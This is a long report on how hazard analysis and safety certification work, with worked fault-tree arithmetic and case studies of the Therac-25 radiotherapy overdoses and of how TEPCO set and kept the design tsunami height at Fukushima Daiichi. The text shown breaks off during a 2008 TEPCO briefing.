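# Failures of certified safety-critical systems and the reliability of hazard-analysis judgment

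## What hazard analysis and certification claim to show

Hazard analysis is the structured search for the ways a machine can cause harm. Engineers do it before an airliner, a nuclear reactor or a radiotherapy machine goes into service. They record each hazard they find, its causes and consequences, and usually an estimate of how often it will arise. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching nose-down without a pilot's command, or a radiation beam at full strength with nothing in place to spread it. Certification comes afterwards, when a government body examines the engineers' work, along with much else, and decides whether people may use the machine.

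Officially approved systems sometimes fail in ways their analysts missed or misjudged. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. Such failures raise the question of how far to trust the analysts' judgment. That question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some of the same engineers have begun to publish judgments about AI.

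Engineers judge what can go wrong and how likely each failure is, and someone, not always an engineer, judges whether the result is acceptable. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, separates these tasks. It calls finding and classifying failures "necessarily qualitative", but lets analysts express probability in words or in numbers. The numbers therefore cover only the failures that people have already identified, and an accurate estimate of how often a pump breaks is no help if nobody listed flooding as a hazard.

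### From functions to targets

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), by two specialists in critical systems, lays out the conventional process in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, search for hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements deal with the hazards, specify the design, then build and verify the system. Finally, they assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The process is iterative, so engineers who add a fire-suppression system must then ask what happens when it fails.

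Describing the environment already requires a large judgment. A reactor could in principle face an endless variety of earthquakes, floods and impacts, so its designers choose bounding cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, and build the plant to survive them. These worst conditions are called the design basis. The design basis depends on what counts as credible, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge is hard to decide. Similarly, aircraft manufacturers need to consider external conditions only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent have established.

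Aircraft engineers next carry out a functional hazard assessment, before the detailed design exists. They list what the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly, and assign each failure a severity class, which determines how rare that failure must be.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency, in words | Average probability per flight hour |
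|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly some injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
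| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step up in severity makes the target a hundred times stricter. The FAA also normally expects a detailed safety analysis for hazardous and catastrophic failures, whereas a good service record on similar equipment may be enough for a major one. No single fault, however improbable, may cause a catastrophic failure. An engineer who classifies a failure one level too low therefore loosens the target and reduces the scrutiny.

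The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave 10⁻⁷. Checking that all possible catastrophic failures together stayed below 10⁻⁷ looked impractical, so they assumed there were no more than a hundred such failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the values because it finds the resulting safety in service acceptable, but it denies that they are accident-rate goals.

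Nobody can directly test a claim of one event per 10⁹ hours, which is one per 114,000 years of continuous flying. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) makes the same point about industrial plants. If analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that they were right. Confidence in the prediction has to come largely from how the analysts did the work.

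### Tracing a failure

Once the targets are set, engineers look for faults that could breach them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works from the bottom up, analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure to its effect on the aircraft. Exhaustive lists are no longer practical for equipment full of microcircuits, so analysts often work with blocks of functions instead of individual parts. They also tend to record only the dominant failure modes. The FAA warns that they can miss an obscure one, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch it.

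In a fault tree, the analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backward to its causes, joining them with logic gates. An AND gate requires every input to occur, while an OR gate requires only one. Engineers have used fault trees since the Minuteman missile and Boeing 747 programmes of the 1960s. Analysts can assign probabilities to the branches, but they must first decide which branches to include. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) states that a tree contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic.

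A small example shows how much rides on that. Suppose a cockpit display works as long as at least one of two sensors works, and suppose the functional hazard assessment rates loss of the display as catastrophic. The target is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Each sensor fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour. The tree has "display lost" at the top and an AND gate below it, with sensor A and sensor B as inputs. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

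10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

The design beats its target by a factor of ten.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from something that disables both: ice, a shared power supply, a technician who makes the same calibration mistake twice. This is a common-cause failure, and it belongs in the tree as a separate branch under an OR gate, with probability 0.05 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining failures are still independent and still multiply:

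(0.95 × 10⁻⁵)² + 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

That is about 5,000 times the first answer. The display now misses its target by a factor of 500 and would pass only if losing it were classified as a "major" failure. A third sensor of the same kind would barely help, since whatever disables the first two would presumably disable it too.

Finally, suppose the analyst forgot the display's software, and a fault in it blanks the screen with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour while both sensors work. The true figure is then about 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times the corrected answer and a million times the original one. All these inputs are invented, and 10⁻⁴ would be poor performance for flight software, but the same reasoning applies to any OR gate. Terms under an OR gate add, so if one is much larger than the rest, the total is close to that term, however carefully anyone worked out the others.

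Safety engineers know both problems well. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, so in the example a shared cause would make the design unacceptable however improbable it was. Manufacturers look for such causes by studying what sits close together in each zone of the aircraft, what outside events such as bird strikes or burst tyres could damage at once, and what errors of design, installation or maintenance could repeat across supposedly separate channels. Engineers who put a number on the shared fraction often derive it from a scored checklist about the design and how people operate it, so a figure like the 5% is itself a judgment.

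Forgotten branches are harder to deal with, because nobody can measure how much risk they leave out. Risk analysts call this doubt completeness uncertainty. Rae and colleagues classify the flaws that undermine quantitative risk assessments, including the omission of natural disasters, human actions, software, organisational failures, and phases such as start-up and maintenance. They rank these omissions among the flaws that leave an assessment "invalid", with more noise than signal. They rank false assumptions of independence one level less severe, among the flaws that leave an assessment usable but inaccurate. The sensor example fits that ordering, though with other numbers it might not.

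Bloomfield and Rushby ask for separate statements in any safety case of how safe the system is and how confident the engineers are in that assessment. Doubt about the assessment can add more to the estimated risk than the failures it covers. For example, an engineer might allow for the shared cause and calculate a 5 × 10⁻⁷ probability of losing the display, but see a 5% chance that the fault tree lacks a branch that would add 10⁻⁴. Including that chance raises the probability to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly eleven times the calculated value, and nearly all of it comes from the possible missing branch.

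Human error is hard to fit into these trees. Nuclear analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate how often operators will fail at a required action. They feed the results into a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates accident frequency from the probabilities of the contributing events. (The chemical industry calls this quantitative risk assessment.) In aviation, the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew error. If a failure looks recognisable and the remedy does not overload the crew, analysts may assume that the pilots will carry it out. This in effect sets the probability of pilot failure to zero, so the result depends on whether the engineers have correctly predicted conditions in the cockpit during the failure.

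### What approval adds

The company seeking approval does most of the analysis. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), written by the US National Transportation Safety Board during the 737 MAX investigations, explains that the manufacturer and its suppliers perform the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. The reviewing engineers can reject a method, question an assumption or ask about a missing hazard. But they start from the applicant's documents, so they can find a wrong number by reading but have to think of a missing hazard themselves.

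The FAA regards meeting the numerical targets as some evidence in a design's favour, "but not necessarily sufficient" evidence. Meeting 10⁻⁹ on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Bloomfield and Rushby call the question of how much risk people should have to live with social and political, and point out that people seem to accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. Engineers can inform that decision, but they have no special authority over it because of their skill with fault trees.

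"Certified" also means different things in different industries.

An aircraft type certificate covers a design, and through it every aircraft built to that design. The claim that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable assumes that airlines operate and maintain the aircraft by approved procedures. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It does not certify software separately because, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, harm occurs in a component's surroundings, so nobody can judge the component's safety without knowing what system it is part of and what it is for.

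A reactor licence covers a particular plant on a particular site, so the analysis includes local earthquakes and floods in the design basis. The licence lasts for decades under continuing supervision, which gives the operator and the regulator repeated chances to revisit the original assumptions as knowledge of the site improves.

Many medical devices in the United States can reach the market on a much narrower showing. To get what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls clearance, the manufacturer must demonstrate that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. It need not show that accidents will be rarer than any fixed rate. The riskiest devices generally go through premarket approval instead, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

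An accident after approval therefore counts against different claims in different industries. If an aircraft is lost to a failure that the manufacturer had put at 10⁻⁹ per hour, that estimate is suspect. If a wave higher than the design basis floods a reactor, the plant may have withstood everything its designers said it would, in which case whoever chose that height made the error. If a device cleared by the FDA injures someone, the comparison with its predecessor may have been fair without showing how dangerous either device was.

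### Clearances and warnings

Safety engineers make two kinds of judgment that need separate treatment. In this report, a clearance is a judgment that a system is acceptably safe, except where the term has its FDA legal meaning. A warning is a judgment that a system is unsafe or that nobody has shown it to be safe.

An engineer who clears a system claims that its fault tree contains every important route to harm and that those routes together are rare enough. An engineer who warns that a system is unsafe needs to identify only one credible route. Adding a forgotten cause under an OR gate can raise the estimated probability of the accident but never lower it. Overlooked hazards therefore make a system look safer than it is, but discovering another hazard does not weaken a warning based on a known one.

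Warnings can be wrong for other reasons, such as the analyst overrating a hazard or overlooking a safeguard. A safeguard enters the fault tree through an AND gate because the accident then also requires the safeguard to fail, so leaving it out makes the system look more dangerous than it is. The milder warning, that nobody has shown the system to be safe, requires no estimate of danger. It is often correct, but it is also easy to make because it applies to almost any newly proposed machine. Its value depends on whether the engineer can name the missing evidence and say what would supply it.

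## Therac-25: a safety analysis that left out software errors

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors. Hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications. Nobody held an official inquiry. Most of what the public knows comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Clark Turner, a lawyer and doctoral student, pieced together from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. They had to infer much of how AECL developed the software, and they learned nothing about the background of the one person who wrote it.

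### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. Hospitals treated shallow tumours with the electrons themselves and deeper ones with X-rays, which the machine produced by aiming the beam at a target.

The raw beam is dangerous, so each mode needs its own equipment in the beam's path. In electron mode, scanning magnets spread the beam out. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-rays, but it absorbs so much of them that the machine needs about a hundred times the electron current. AECL mounted both sets of equipment on a rotating turntable. The turntable's third position held a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off there. The main hazard was a beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

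An earlier model, the Therac-20, had guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and protective circuits that worked independently of its computer. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software instead. The computer moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches and allowed or blocked the beam accordingly. The programmer built on code begun in 1972 for the even older Therac-6, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20.

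The FDA cleared the Therac-25 as substantially equivalent to a machine already on sale, so AECL did not have to go through premarket approval. According to the Online Ethics Center, the case for equivalence rested partly on the software being based on software already in use. That earlier software had run on machines with hardware interlocks, most of which the Therac-25 lacked. In *Medical Devices* (1988), the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, suggested that Congress clarify how far the FDA should evaluate the effects of technological changes when it clears devices in this way.

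Leveson and Turner mention no outside review of AECL's original safety analysis before the accidents. When hospitals complained in March 1987 that no independent expert had evaluated the software, AECL's quality assurance manager replied that two outside experts had reviewed it, but he could not name them. That year J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute proposed that an independent panel analyse the safety of every new type of accelerator before hospitals used it.

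### The 1983 fault tree

AECL carried out its first safety analysis in March 1983, in the form of a fault tree. The analysts made three assumptions about the computer:

1. Extensive testing, on a simulator and in the field, had reduced programming errors. The analysis left out any that remained.
2. Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. Computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

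Software does not wear out, but it can contain design errors from the first day, which take effect whenever the right inputs arrive. The analysts traced computer errors only to hardware and random noise, so their fault tree left out design errors in the software. Finding those errors therefore depended entirely on testing, for which there was little evidence. AECL's quality assurance manager later testified that the company had done a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and had mostly tested the machine as a whole. He told hospitals that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

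The fault tree contained boxes for computer failure. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, and justified neither number. Leveson and Turner report both without a unit, so they could be rates per hour, per treatment or something else. Both numbers appear to cover only hardware failures, given the analysis's assumptions.

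Even if the hardware figures were right, a programming error would account for most of the total if it selected the wrong mode much more often than faulty hardware did. The forgotten software fault in the cockpit display example had the same effect.

### What the safe record had measured

AECL's appeal to field experience was understandable, because it seems reasonable to trust software that has run for years without hurting anybody. Leveson, in *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her textbook on system safety, notes that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. The older machines that shared some of its code also had long clinical histories.

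The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 for teaching. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that certain ways of editing the treatment data caused the shutdowns. The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that had caused two of the Therac-25 overdoses, both in Texas, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

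The absence of injuries on the Therac-20 was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the error arises once in 1,000 treatments and the interlock fails to stop one in 100,000 of these errors. Patients would suffer an overdose once in 100 million treatments, and the software would appear safe. Without the interlock, the rate would be one in 1,000. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which the software is used, and does not transfer when the software is reused in another. The blown fuses were better evidence about the software than the lack of injuries, but apparently nobody had investigated them as a software problem.

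### The fault at Tyler

The two overdoses at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler happened in March and April 1986, with the same operator at the controls. AECL's description of the fault leaves some gaps, but the main steps were these:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She pressed the return key through the remaining fields to the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the software recorded that data entry was complete.
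2. The software stored the chosen mode and energy in two bytes. One routine read the first byte, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds had passed.
4. The software was supposed to watch for edits during this wait. It watched only while a particular flag was on, and it switched that flag off after its first short delay, so it missed the change.
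5. A separate routine, running at the same time, read the second byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. Once the magnets were ready, the first routine checked that data entry was complete. The cursor had reached the command line once, which was all that the check required, so the software moved on without rereading the mode.

The beam now had X-ray settings while the turntable was in the electron position, and the software appears not to have compared them. The beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the display showed a large underdose. In March, it showed 6 units out of the 202 requested. The screen read "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documentation explained only as a "dose input 2" error, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. Pauses like this were routine, and another clinic saw about forty dose-rate malfunctions on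 some days. The operator pressed the key and the machine fired again.

A slow typist would not have triggered this fault. The operator had become fast through months of using the machine safely, and that speed made the accident more likely.

### The fault at Yakima

The January 1987 overdose at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state came from a different error. The operator had put the turntable in its mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command to move it back for treatment.

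While the machine prepared for a treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable, and the software checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable was stored in one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command at one of those moments, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path. Over two attempts, the patient probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

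AECL corrected this by setting the variable to a fixed value on each pass instead of adding one to it. Ed Miller, who directed the FDA's standards enforcement for such devices, thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment.

### What AECL concluded after each overdose

| Overdose | Estimated dose in rads (a typical treatment is about 200) | AECL's judgment at the time |
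|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | An unspread electron beam is not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Probably a faulty position switch |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, but below the later Yakima dose | Neither the machine nor the operator could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose is not possible, perhaps an electric shock |
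| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 | A software fault, once the hospital had shown how to reproduce it |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | A second software fault, after a week of checking the hardware |

At Hamilton the machine stopped five times and displayed "no dose" each time, and the operator kept telling it to proceed. AECL suspected that one of the three turntable switches had failed briefly. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but when they wired in the suspected error, they found that a single bad switch could give the computer an ambiguous reading of the turntable's position. They redesigned the signal to tolerate one bad switch and added a software check on the turntable's movement. AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its final report to the FDA, the company admitted that it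 could only suspect the cause.

Leveson and Turner guess that AECL took a typical switch failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ and multiplied it by the failure probabilities of other safeguards. That calculation could be correct for one branch of the fault tree. But if switches cause overdoses at rate *m* and software causes them at rate *s*, the redesign changes the total from *m* + *s* to *m*/100,000 + *s*. If software accounts for nearly all of the risk, the redesign barely reduces the total. The symptoms at Hamilton resembled those of the later Yakima overdose, so Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

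The figure then made the next accident harder to recognize. In December 1985 a patient at Yakima developed striped burns on her hip, and the staff considered the machine, her chemotherapy and her heating pad as possible causes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that after an improvement of "10,000,000 percent" they had not believed a malfunction was possible. AECL sent the hospital two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burns, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then a patient in Georgia had sued the company over her burns, and AECL had investigated the injury at Hamilton.

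AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine at Tyler after the March overdose and could not reproduce the malfunction. They suggested an electric shock as the cause, but an independent firm ruled that out, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another man, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that it required fast typing.

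### The people who asked for an independent check

Others had judged the machine's safety more accurately in 1985, though they found neither programming error. After the Hamilton accident, the clinic hired a consultant, who concluded in September that the turntable needed a position check independent of the computer. He suggested a potentiometer, a simple electrical position sensor. Gordon Symonds, who headed the section for advanced X-ray systems at Canada's radiation regulator, analysed the whole design and criticised both its hardware and its software. He listed four changes needed to comply with Canadian law, including one that would have made the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction instead of letting the operator continue by pressing one key.

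The regulator sent AECL these demands in November 1985 and also asked for the independent position check. AECL, which had already changed the switches, cut the number of permitted retries from five to three but did not install the check. According to Leveson, the Hamilton clinic eventually installed one on its own machine. The FDA had meanwhile classed the Hamilton problem as moderate, audited AECL's modifications and let American hospitals return to normal operation, so it too had accepted the switch theory.

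These warnings were useful because they described a missing safeguard and how to add it. An independent check that blocked the beam would very likely have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose, when the turntable was clearly in the wrong position. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in a valid position for electrons but the beam settings were wrong. A full shutdown after the first malfunction would probably have spared the March patient his second exposure but not his first.

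### The second safety analysis

After the Tyler overdoses, the FDA demanded a plan of corrections, which AECL took through five revisions. In September 1986 the company wrote that its changes improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". It had not yet installed them when the Yakima overdose occurred four months later, in 1987, and AECL's quality assurance manager maintained that they would have prevented it. But in February 1987 an FDA director wrote that he was not convinced that the software had no other dangerous faults, and the agency had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use, advice that stayed in effect until August.

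The corrections included a new safety analysis, which AECL finished in 1988. The analysts now counted software as a possible cause and gave every software failure the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's history. They acknowledged that many of their results depended on this choice. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares using a single rate to assigning one failure rate to every possible fault in a car.

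AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The inspection found no faulty paths in the routines for beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was too complex and the time too short for this result to give much confidence. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. This reasoning was sounder than the 1983 analysis because it did not depend on the 10⁻⁴ figure being correct. Miller reasoned similarly at the FDA. He could not promise that all the software errors were gone, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent a catastrophe when the next one appeared.

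### How often the machine overdosed patients

Nobody published a count of Therac-25 treatments, but a rough estimate is possible:

- **Time in service:** eleven machines, averaging two years each up to January 1987. The first started in 1983, but those at Marietta and Hamilton had been running for only about six months by mid-1985.
- **Patients:** 250 per machine per year, because Tyler treated just over 500 in two years. Other hospitals may have been busier or quieter.
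- **Sessions:** 25 per patient. One Tyler patient's prescription implied about 33, and the Hamilton patient was on her 24th.
- **Overdoses:** the six known cases, counted once per patient.

That gives 11 × 2 × 250 × 25 = 137,500 treatments. Six overdoses in 137,500 treatments is a rate of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 23,000. With 15 sessions per patient and a year and a half of service, the rate is about one in 10,000. With 35 sessions and three years, it is about one in 48,000. Unreported overdoses would make the true rate higher.

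At the central estimate, a hospital that ran 10,000 trial treatments would have had about a 65% chance of seeing no overdose. If each machine ran for 2,000 hours a year, the overdose rate would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is close to AECL's later figure for software. The match is partly a coincidence, because AECL applied its figure to each kind of software failure rather than to overdoses as a whole.

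The 1983 figures are harder to compare with the observed rate because their unit is missing. The observed rate was about 11,000 times higher than 4 × 10⁻⁹ if that figure was per treatment, and about 34,000 times higher if it was per hour. For 10⁻¹¹, the ratio is in the millions either way. AECL's estimates of how often its hardware would fail may still have been accurate. The fault tree was a poor guide to overdoses because the analysts had excluded software errors, which turned out to be the important cause.

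### Was this mature practice?

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, looked back after thirty years and found the same habits in many industries. She writes that in every software-related accident she had studied, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she studied accidents and so would not have come across assessments of systems that never failed. Such assessments are also so common that many failed systems would have had one anyway. She also points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bars probabilities about the future as evidence. It had lost no submarine in 54 years, compared with one every three years before it began. The record is impressive, but the programme presumably changed much more than the rules on evidence.

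The Therac-25 may also be an unfair test of hazard analysis. Fault trees were some twenty years old in 1983, but their use on software was new. Even a decade later, Leveson and Turner found few published safety analyses of software, and one of those, from 1989, concerned nuclear shutdown software written by another division of AECL. They also describe the case as unusual, because most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the software's requirements rather than errors in the code. On this view, the 1983 analysis shows how a familiar method can fail when analysts apply it to an unfamiliar technology, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the same people could judge a pump or a relay.

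AECL could still have avoided most of this with existing engineering knowledge. Hardware interlocks were standard on such machines, and engineers already knew that a single failure should not be able to cause a catastrophe. Following up reports of burned patients required no theory. Despite the immature state of software knowledge in 1985, the Hamilton consultant asked for a position sensor that year.

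## Fukushima Daiichi: how the design tsunami was set and kept

Fukushima Daiichi was a six-reactor plant on Japan's north-east coast, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Unlike AECL's analysts, who left software errors out of their fault tree, TEPCO included a tsunami in the design basis from the start, but it set the height too low. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake offshore raised a tsunami far above that height. The water flooded the plant and cut off its power. Three reactor cores melted, and explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

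Heights at the site are relative to a reference level at the port of Onahama, 50 km to the south. The seawater pumps that removed heat from the reactors stood at 4 m, Units 1 to 4 at 10 m, and Units 5 and 6 at 13 m.

### The licensed height

TEPCO's first licence, from 1966, set the design tsunami at 3.122 m, and the licensed height was unchanged in March 2011. The company took this figure from the tide record at Onahama during the 1960 tsunami from Chile. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 study by about 180 experts for the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes the use of historical records as common practice in the 1960s. But that practice included a conservative allowance for events rarer than any on record, and the IAEA found no such allowance in TEPCO's figure. TEPCO's records covered a few hundred years, whereas reactor designers typically consider events that recur about once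 in 10,000 years.

The tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) point out in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that giving a height to the nearest millimetre implied an accuracy that is impossible even today. They also describe how TEPCO created much of the exposure itself by cutting the site, originally a coastal bluff about 30 m high, down to 10 m. This made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater, and put the foundations closer to bedrock.

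Tohoku Electric made a safer choice at Onagawa, 120 km to the north. Its engineers also derived a tsunami of about 3 m from historical sources. However, they knew that large tsunamis had struck the region in 869 and 1611. They had no local heights for either, but they built the plant at 14.8 m. In 2011 the water there reached about 13 m. Geography may partly explain why the two companies chose differently, because Onagawa lies among V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, while the coast at Fukushima is straight.

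### How the 2002 method chose its earthquakes

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a standard method for calculating design tsunamis by computer. In outline, the analysts:

1. divided the sea floor around Japan into zones and gave each one an earthquake taken from the historical record;
2. modelled the fault that best reproduced the heights the historical tsunami had reached along the coast;
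3. varied the fault's position, depth, angle and direction, and simulated a tsunami each time;
4. took the highest and lowest water levels at the plant, and checked that these exceeded every historical tsunami there.

TEPCO ran 145 simulations. The highest water level, 5.7 m, came from simulating a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, whose magnitude the engineers rounded up from 7.9 to 8.

The third step varied each earthquake to account for uncertainty, but it could not add a large earthquake where the historical record had none. The record had none for the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, where one tectonic plate slides under another, so TEPCO's calculation included no source there.

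The absence of large earthquakes from a short record is weak evidence that a stretch of the trench is safe. If they strike the stretch at random, once in 1,000 years on average, the chance that a 400-year record contains none is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If they average one every 10,000 years, the chance is 96%. TEPCO could not tell from such a record whether the stretch was safe or large earthquakes there were infrequent.

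The rest of the method worked reasonably well. The IAEA concludes that it gave conservative tsunami heights once analysts placed a large enough earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. The error was leaving out such an earthquake, the equivalent of omitting a branch from a fault tree.

TEPCO responded to the 5.7 m result by raising seawater pumps. In 2009 better data on the seabed and tides brought the figure to 6.1 m, the last revision before the accident, and the company raised pumps again. The reactor buildings still appeared to have nearly 4 m to spare.

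TEPCO recalculated voluntarily. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plant, never asked it to, and TEPCO never formally submitted the results. NISA knew about them but did not review, approve or reject them. The estimate had almost doubled, and the most dangerous tsunami source was now identified as the sea off Fukushima instead of Chile, but according to the IAEA neither change caught NISA's attention before the accident.

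### The evidence for a higher wave

In July 2002, five months after the JSCE published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion contradicted it in an assessment that treated the trench as a single zone, from northern Honshu to the sea near Tokyo. An earthquake in the northern part had raised a 38 m tsunami in 1896. The Headquarters concluded that a similar earthquake could occur anywhere in the zone, with a probability of about 20% in 30 years.

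That 20% came from three earthquakes, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Three in about 400 years is a rate of 0.0075 per year, which gives a 30-year probability of 1 − e^(−0.0075 × 30), or about 20%. The panel's experts had disagreed about where the 1611 earthquake occurred. Before publication, disaster officials at the Cabinet Office complained that no geological survey supported treating the zone as uniform, and persuaded the Headquarters to add a caution about the limited data. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in both the zone and the probability as C, "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. These details appear in a June 2025 judgment of the Tokyo High Court, published by the Courts of Japan.

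Confidence in the assessment was low, but when a JSCE panel surveyed experts in 2004, the seismologists on average gave a weight of 0.6 to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that they could not happen off Fukushima. The 2002 method could not use these weights, because analysts had to either include a source or leave it out, and leaving it out treated the 0.6 as zero.

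TEPCO had one calculation that weighted the two views. In 2004 its engineering subsidiary gave them equal weight and estimated that a tsunami would reach 10 m at Unit 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. TEPCO presented similar results at a conference in 2006 but did not regard them as real frequencies, and the High Court later described the technique as unfinished. If the estimate had been right, the chance of such a wave in forty years would have been about 0.04%, and the chance that at least one of twenty plants with the same estimate would flood in that time would have been about 0.8%. It is much more likely that the estimate was too low than that Fukushima Daiichi was unlucky.

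Meanwhile, geologists were studying the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. By 2001 there were signs that tsunamis of this size recurred every 800 to 1,100 years, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). In 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues proposed models of the fault responsible, but they needed more sediment surveys to settle the question. TEPCO dug boreholes at five places near its two Fukushima plants, found tsunami deposits at the two northern ones but not the three southern ones, and proposed further investigation. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote a Japanese seismologist who said there was no recorded damage at the plant's site because a high cliff had stood there.

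### The 2008 calculation

In 2006 Japan revised its earthquake guidelines for reactors, adding a requirement on tsunamis, and NISA told operators to recheck their plants. TEPCO's tsunami engineers believed they could not pass this review if they ignored the government's assessment, partly because some of the experts who had worked on it would also review the plants. They had the subsidiary apply the JSCE method to a new source, the 1896 earthquake moved south to the trench off Fukushima.

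The results arrived in March and April 2008. The calculated tsunami reached 8.4 to 10.2 m along the waterfront, with run-up heights of 13.7 m at the northern end of the site and 15.7 m at the southern end, where the water would be 5.7 m deep on the ground that held Units 1 to 4.

On 10 June the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. They said that if TEPCO relied on a wall alone to keep the water out, it would need one 10 m high on top of the 10 m ground. The main presenter conceded that there was no seismological reason to use the 1896 fault as the model and that the government's assessment gave no clear grounds for its view, but he said science could not rule it out. The engineers' papers proposed consulting outside experts but noted a "risk" in showing them the current results.

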